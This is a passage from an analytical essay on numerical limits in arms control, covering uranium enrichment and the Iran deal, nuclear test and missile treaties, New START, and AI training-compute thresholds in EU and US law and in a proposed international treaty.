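| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The early stages of enrichment take so much work because a plant must process a huge mass of uranium-238 to remove most of it. Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 4.5 separative work units (SWU) when starting from 60 percent enrichment, compared with 69 from 3.67 percent, so the same centrifuges could finish about 15 times sooner.

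Manufacturers often enrich research reactor fuel to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium, much as French companies stop at 49 employees to stay under a legal threshold of 50. This is partly what governments wanted, since they have spent decades persuading reactor operators to give up highly enriched fuel. But enriching uranium to 19.75 percent takes almost as much work as enriching it to 20 percent, so a large stock of this fuel would give a government a long head start toward weapons-grade uranium.

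### The limits in the 2015 deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set numerical limits on Iran's uranium. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power reactors. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes into centrifuges. In return, the other countries lifted sanctions.

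The limits on enrichment and stockpile size depended on each other. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes 64 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a large enough stock could move quickly towards a bomb. But 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contains only about 203 kg of uranium. According to the figures in the table, this would yield less than 8 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a little over a quarter of a significant quantity. Iran would have needed to enrich much more natural uranium to make up the difference, and inspectors would probably have noticed.

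The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then argued that the deal allowed it to stop meeting its own commitments. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg limit and, a few days later, the 3.67 percent limit. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Iran announced these steps and IAEA inspectors confirmed them, so hardly anyone disputed the measurements.

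Deciding how to respond to breaches was harder. Disputes went to a commission of the participating governments, but the United States, which had the most powerful sanctions, had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in January 2020, without result. In 2025 they used a clause that restored earlier United Nations sanctions, which took effect that September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful.

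All provisions of the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal were also due to end in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption (resolution reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). By then Iran's stock was far above both limits. The IAEA estimated that before the military strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

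### Who judged Iran, and what followed

Iran enriched hundreds of kilograms of uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. This broke the limits of the 2015 deal, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid it. The formal case against Iran under its safeguards agreement concerned traces of uranium that IAEA inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared. The inspectors spent years asking where the traces came from, and on 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors found Iran in "non-compliance" for failing to explain them, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

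Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for safety reasons, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's Persian version of the agency's November 2026 report. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, but the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

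The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. It was the first such referral in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Niger voted against, as did Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

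Iran accuses Western governments of turning the IAEA into a tool of war. Its envoy noted that the attack came a day after the Board's finding, and Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* adds that the 2026 war started a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. This timing gives governments a reason to fear that what they tell inspectors could help an enemy choose targets, which would make future inspections harder, but it does not show that the inspectors helped plan the strikes. Iran's complaint also doesn't explain its earlier conduct, because by the Board's account it had been failing to cooperate over the undeclared sites since 2019.

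Since losing access in Iran, the IAEA has been unable to apply its own standards. Its 2001 glossary set a goal of detecting the diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for about 17 months. Grossi wrote on 13 November that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency also does not know the location of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. It is increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant in 2025, but inspectors have never visited it.

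This is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Much of the uranium may still be where it was before the strikes, and the IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kg of the 60 percent material remains at one site. *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that he had seen no evidence of repairs at the damaged plants. But a material balance requires a measurement of the closing stock, which nobody outside Iran can make.

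Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, and Grossi has proposed returning to the other sites gradually. In November, Iran told the agency that monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume once conditions allowed (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added the condition that the IAEA must condemn the American and Israeli strikes before it can demand to inspect the sites they hit (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

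## Limits on nuclear tests, missiles and warheads

Hernández's nuclear examples also include test yields and missile ranges. Most of these numbers are limits that governments promised not to cross, unlike the 8 kg figure for plutonium, which a country may legally exceed. Only the oldest of the treaties containing these limits is still in force.

| Agreement | What it forbids or discourages | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
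|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten Hiroshima bombs | Binding on Washington and Moscow since 1990 | In force, but both have stopped large tests altogether |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Not in force | American accusations of small secret tests |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Binding from 1988 to 2019 | Ended |
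| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Voluntary | Washington has loosened its policy on drones |
| New START (2010) | More than 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, or 800 launchers and bombers in total | Binding from 2011 to 2026 | Expired without a replacement |

### The 150-kiloton limit

American and Soviet delegations drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty without agreeing on how many kilotons to allow (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator recalls that they left the number to their leaders. He expected a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons, partly because allowing one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) tests would have been hard to defend to other countries.

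The 150-kiloton limit came from a political bargain, but it did forbid tests that both militaries were conducting. Each had carried out many tests above the limit in the preceding decade, according to a 1976 American government paper, Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. Neither country ratified the treaty at first. In 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

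American officials had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. An explosion's magnitude rises with the logarithm of its yield, but the relationship depends on the rock. Seismologists commonly use these formulas, with the yield Y in kilotons:

*Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y*

*eastern Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y*

A 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, because the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves. Someone who applied the Nevada formula for converting magnitude to yield to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would estimate it at about 465 kilotons and accuse Moscow of cheating. Even with the right formula, an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8.

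The Reagan administration called several Soviet tests likely violations, while many seismologists thought it had not corrected enough for the geology. The dispute held up the treaty in the Senate. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions on site. The scientists lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which let them calculate the yield without distant seismic stations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with making ratification possible.

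The treaty took effect in December 1990 with a new protocol that provided for these measurements whenever a country planned a test above 50 kilotons. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier.

The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. This is almost the opposite of the strict liability that Hernández wants. Without the allowance, a cautious government would have had to aim well below 150 kilotons, and a small miscalculation could have caused a diplomatic crisis.

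### Zero yield

Article I of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and the treaty contains no yield figure. The Arms Control Association explains that the "zero yield" interpretation comes from the negotiating record. President Clinton proposed a zero-yield ban in August 1995, and Russia agreed that October, according to FAS's *The Status of Negotiations*. Britain and France had wanted an exception for safety tests but withdrew the proposal that year (UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*).

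Under a limit of zero, any nuclear explosion is a breach, so nobody needs to estimate the yield, which is the main difficulty of the 150-kiloton limit. But an inspector still has to establish that one occurred, and small explosions are hard to detect. The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations and can detect an explosion of about 500 tonnes, according to Kommersant's *WSJ: США ведут тайные переговоры с Китаем* (2026). Below that level, governments depend mostly on their own intelligence.

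American scientists legally explode small amounts of plutonium with conventional explosives in tunnels in Nevada, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A slightly larger amount of plutonium could start one and release as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT. That experiment would be illegal under the zero-yield reading, but it would look much the same from outside the tunnel.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, says the treaty never defines an explosion. He suggests that China and Russia may think it allows very small chain reactions (NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026)). But the American official Christopher Yeaw has acknowledged that all five recognised nuclear powers accepted the stricter reading during the negotiations (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*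 (2026)).

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its main test site. Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 that was almost certainly a single explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, agreed that the ratios of the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so he could not rule out a natural event. The treaty's organisation reported two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not determine their cause from this data alone. China denies any test and accuses Washington of looking for a pretext to resume its own (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

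American officials also say that China uses "decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. A suitable cavity can weaken the signal about 70-fold. If the Kazakhstan formula is applied far below the yields it was meant for, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes without muffling and nearly 400 tonnes with it. American officials put the explosion at 10 tonnes. The published seismic evidence is not enough to confirm that figure or that a bomb went off.

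Inspectors could visit Lop Nur if the treaty were in force, but all 44 listed countries must ratify it first. China and the United States are among those that have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Other ways of checking for tests are still at an early stage. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)). It has also discussed reciprocal site visits with China. One source told CNN that the Chinese had first raised the idea (Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*), but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association's magazine.

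In October the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". That is an overstatement, because the alleged Chinese explosion was only 1/15,000 of the old 150-kiloton limit, and no major power is known to have carried out a large test since 1996, even though the treaty has never fully bound any of them. The American complaint is stronger for tiny tests. Yeaw says secret tests of this kind could help Russia develop short-range nuclear weapons, though other experts dispute the assessment that Russia has carried them out.

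### The missile ban that ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors watched missiles being crushed, burned and blown up, and some inspectors lived for years outside the gates of a missile factory in the other country.

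A complete ban is easier to inspect than a quota. If a country may keep 200 missiles, an inspector who sees one has to work out whether the country has more than 200. Under the INF Treaty, one banned missile was enough to prove a breach. But the ban covered only ground-launched missiles. A ship could legally carry a cruise missile with a range of 2,000 km, so engineers on both sides kept the skills and designs they would need to build a ground-launched version.

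The dispute that ended the treaty was about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and later named the missile. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested it to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested it to less than 500 km from a mobile ground launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a banned missile.

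Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and the missile's container to foreign officers, but they could not measure the missile's range from a static display. Russia made counter-accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections could not help settle these disputes because they had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

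The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, with the support of its NATO allies. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km. Apart from Russian cheating, the United States also had reason to leave because China was not a party and had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range.

### The export line at 300 km

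The Missile Technology Control Regime has 35 member governments. Christopher Ford, who ran American policy on the regime, describes their undertakings as political commitments in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). Members agree to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of any complete missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km. The regime does not limit which missiles members may build.

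A missile can fly further with a lighter load, so one that carries 700 kg for 250 km might carry 500 kg for more than 300 km. The regime's annex, which the South African Government has published, therefore requires officials to take this trade-off into account. Manufacturers have still designed products to stay within the limits. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg.

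The line has caused the most trouble with drones. In 1987, a large unmanned aircraft was similar to a cruise missile, and the regime treats them alike. Air forces now use such drones mainly for surveillance and dropping small bombs, and return them to base. A piloted fighter can carry a nuclear bomb much further, but the regime does not cover piloted aircraft.

*U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how the United States avoided this restriction. In 2017 and 2018, the United States asked the regime's other members to relax the rule for slower drones. Without waiting for an agreed change, it announced in 2020 that it would treat certain drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as less sensitive items. The Biden administration kept that policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review drone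 exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. The change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters report cited in Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025).

The American government argues that the old policy let China and Turkey take the drone market. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform, arguing that supplying allies with American missiles and drones makes the world safer. The main objection is that relaxing the rule sets a precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that doing so for drones could help justify doing the same for conventionally armed missiles. The rule did group drones with the wrong weapons, but a member that changes a shared rule alone has no good grounds to object when another member does so for its own product.

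### Counting warheads

New START limited each country's long-range nuclear forces to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

For missiles, the two sides counted the warheads actually on board. Inspectors could make up to 18 base visits a year to check the declared numbers. At a missile base, they could pick one missile and count the objects on its nose, though the host could cover the objects to hide their design.

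Each bomber counted as one warhead, though a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Fifty B-52s would therefore count as 50 warheads toward the 1,550 limit but could carry 1,000. In peacetime, neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so the actual number would usually have been zero. Negotiators also worried less about bombers because they take hours to reach a target, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack. The rule was precise and easy to check, but it made the total misleading. Partly because of this rule, experts estimate that each country has about 1,700 deployed warheads (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

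Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia stopped exchanging data, but both governments said they would keep to the limits. The State Department later reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but it could not be certain without inspections.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a treaty that included China (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). China refuses, pointing out that it has about 600 warheads while the United States has about 5,000.

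Nothing has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no limits (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). Their declaration gave no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). But Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, which may make negotiated limits slightly more likely.

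### Did the limits cause the restraint?

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that good compliance with treaties proves little about whether they change behaviour, because governments mostly sign agreements that require what they already intended to do. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had argued a few years earlier that treaties do change behaviour, because a government that has signed one must report, answer questions and justify its actions, and its officials start to plan around the rules.

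The test record has evidence for both views. By the 1970s, missiles were becoming more accurate and needed less powerful warheads, so military leaders were losing interest in very large explosions anyway. But the United States carried out several tests far above 150 kilotons in the months before the limit took effect at the end of March 1976. It would have had no reason to hurry if it had already decided to stop such large tests.

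New START is a better test, because bunching just below a limit suggests that the limit is restricting someone. In September 2022, in the last full exchange of data, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum. The United States declared 1,420 warheads but 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit. To meet the limits, it had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen tubes and barred the navy from committing the money before March 2026, just after the treaty was due to expire.

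The treaty clearly changed those submarines, but the negotiators had chosen limits fairly close to what both sides were planning, so the change does not show that either country would otherwise have built thousands more weapons. The limits seem to have caused a little more restraint after both countries had made the larger decision to end the arms race, which no treaty could have forced on them.

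Precision alone explains little about which limits lasted. The INF Treaty collapsed even though its range limits were exact. The major powers have avoided large nuclear tests for three decades, mostly under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which sets no numerical threshold and is not in force. Inspection mattered more, mainly because it settled honest doubts about compliance, as in the dispute over the yields of Soviet tests. But the United States and Russia said they were keeping to New START's limits long after inspections stopped in 2020, probably because neither wanted to pay for an arms race. They no longer shared that interest in the INF Treaty's limits once Russia wanted a missile the treaty banned and the United States began to worry about China.

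### When a great power crosses the line

None of these agreements sets a fine or other fixed penalty. If one party seriously breaks a treaty, international law allows the other to suspend or leave it. This remedy is awkward because it also frees the violator from the treaty's limits. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia no longer had to hide its intermediate-range missiles. It fired a new one at Ukraine in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy such weapons. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a country like Iran, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto sanctions against themselves.

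A milder response is to withhold only what the other side withholds. When Russia stopped sharing data under New START, the United States stopped too, but it stayed within the treaty's limits. This kept the limits, the most important part of the treaty, in force until it expired, but did not bring the inspectors back.

Pressure has worked at least once. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites. Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down. Nobody could dispute where the radar was, and Moscow wanted the new treaty. In the dispute over the 9M729 missile, the two sides disagreed about the facts, and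 Washington had no comparable deal to withhold.

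## Training-compute thresholds for AI

Legislators who want a measurable threshold for AI, comparable to a test yield or a weight of plutonium, have mostly chosen training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one such operation.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter than a word on average. To predict one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It needs roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a simple estimate:

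*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the European Union's main threshold of 10^25 and about a third of California's threshold of 10^26. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was close to this size.

The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who entered the full parameter count would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

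A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula as the number of chips, multiplied by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the average share of that speed it reached. Nvidia's H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second. With 16,000 of them at 40 percent of peak speed, a company would need about 66 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

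The guidelines accept any method that the company judges accurate to within 30 percent. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and still have followed the guidelines.

Companies also need to know which operations belong in the total. Under the guidelines, a company that generates its own private training text must count the computation used to generate it, even for text it throws away. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which it copied abilities. These choices are reasonable, but other lawmakers could easily make different ones.

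### The European trigger

The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10^23 in its sample came from universities and non-profit groups. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even at 10^24.

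The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Notification is often due before training starts, because the company has already reserved the chips and knows how much compute it will use. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

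The developer may try to rebut the presumption, for example with forecasts that the model will perform poorly on tests. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, so officials can make exceptions in both directions.

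Someone who modifies another company's model may become responsible for it too. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, usually indicated by using more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

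### The American triggers

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The same figure appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. No research had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the bill's supporters meant the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

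The state laws also set a revenue threshold. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, though in California, for example, they must still report critical safety incidents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that another state law modeled on California's uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

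Revenue is a convenient measure because companies already have to record it, and a revenue threshold exempts small businesses from the heavier duties. But a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before selling anything. It would also be exempt, during the period when outsiders know least about its work.

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's starts in January 2027. Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

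All of these thresholds trigger duties but forbid nothing. A company may train a model with 10^27 operations or more, and fines apply only if it neglects the duties that follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, defends this restraint and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that stricter state bills have failed, while modest ones that reflect existing industry practice have become law.

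Congress could still displace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. All three state laws cover transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's also covers audits. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

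### A treaty with a limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, wants a limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

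| Training compute | Rule | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty | Inspectors must approve the run |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Documentation and copyright duties |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty | Ban on training |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification, risk management and incident reports |
| 10^25 | Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban during a pause, then approval before release |
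| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties for large companies |

Training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 36 times the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using these models, but not add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to any of them. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

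The draft treaty defines superintelligence by its outcome, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Hernández considers this kind of definition unenforceable. But the draft also states that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector would therefore need to prove only the size of the training run, so liability for a breach would be strict.

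### Checking the limit

Verification would begin with finding the chips. Each country would have 120 days to move all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s to declared sites and send a register of these clusters to a new international body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Large data centres are easy to find because of their buildings and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate those with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, where governments would have to rely on sales records, police work and informants. The treaty's threshold is 16 H100s, well within the range they expect to be difficult.

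Inspectors would then watch the factories so that no new chips reach undeclared sites. Countries would need approval for every transfer of AI chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. The supply chain has few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites are doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, install cameras, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it produces the same result. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

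Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the international body all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only methods on an approved list. If worrying abilities appeared during training, the body could order a pause.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each one requires consensus on an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The provision is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a stronger rule under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The drafters may have judged that neither government would accept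 such a rule, and they rely instead on each side's intelligence services.

The 16-chip threshold also leaves a gap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models after about 73 days. Lowering the threshold to eight chips, which they mention as a possibility, would double the time to about five months.

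The authors admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also accept that it would mean forgoing useful technology, end the United States' lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because they believe AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. A reader who considers extinction much less likely than they do will probably find a ban at 10^24 disproportionate, since it would have stopped many models that have done no great harm.

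### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a task that once took *C* operations takes *C*/3^*t* after *t* years. The table also includes faster declines, sixfold and sixteenfold a year, to show how much depends on this figure.

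| Yearly fall in required compute | Needed after 2 years for what took 10^25 | Time until a tenth is enough | Time until 10^22 is enough for what took 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months | 1.7 years |

The last column matters most for the treaty. Even at the slowest rate, in about four years 16 unmonitored H100s could produce in a week an ability that now requires a forbidden training run. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

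MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Governments would forbid work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, interview researchers, and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But a small group with ordinary computers might develop a new method in secret, which Scher and colleagues concede would be hard to detect. Because the compute limit depends on the research ban, it is much harder to enforce than one would expect from the number alone.

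The threefold figure is itself uncertain, because it comes mainly from measuring how well models predict text. The compute needed for the abilities that worry governments, such as helping to design a biological weapon, may fall at a different rate.

Lawmakers must keep lowering a compute threshold as methods improve if they want it to cover a fixed level of danger. If they want it to cover only the most advanced models, they must raise it, because leading companies use more computation each year and others follow them past the old threshold. The EU AI Act takes the second approach, since it compares each model with the most advanced ones.

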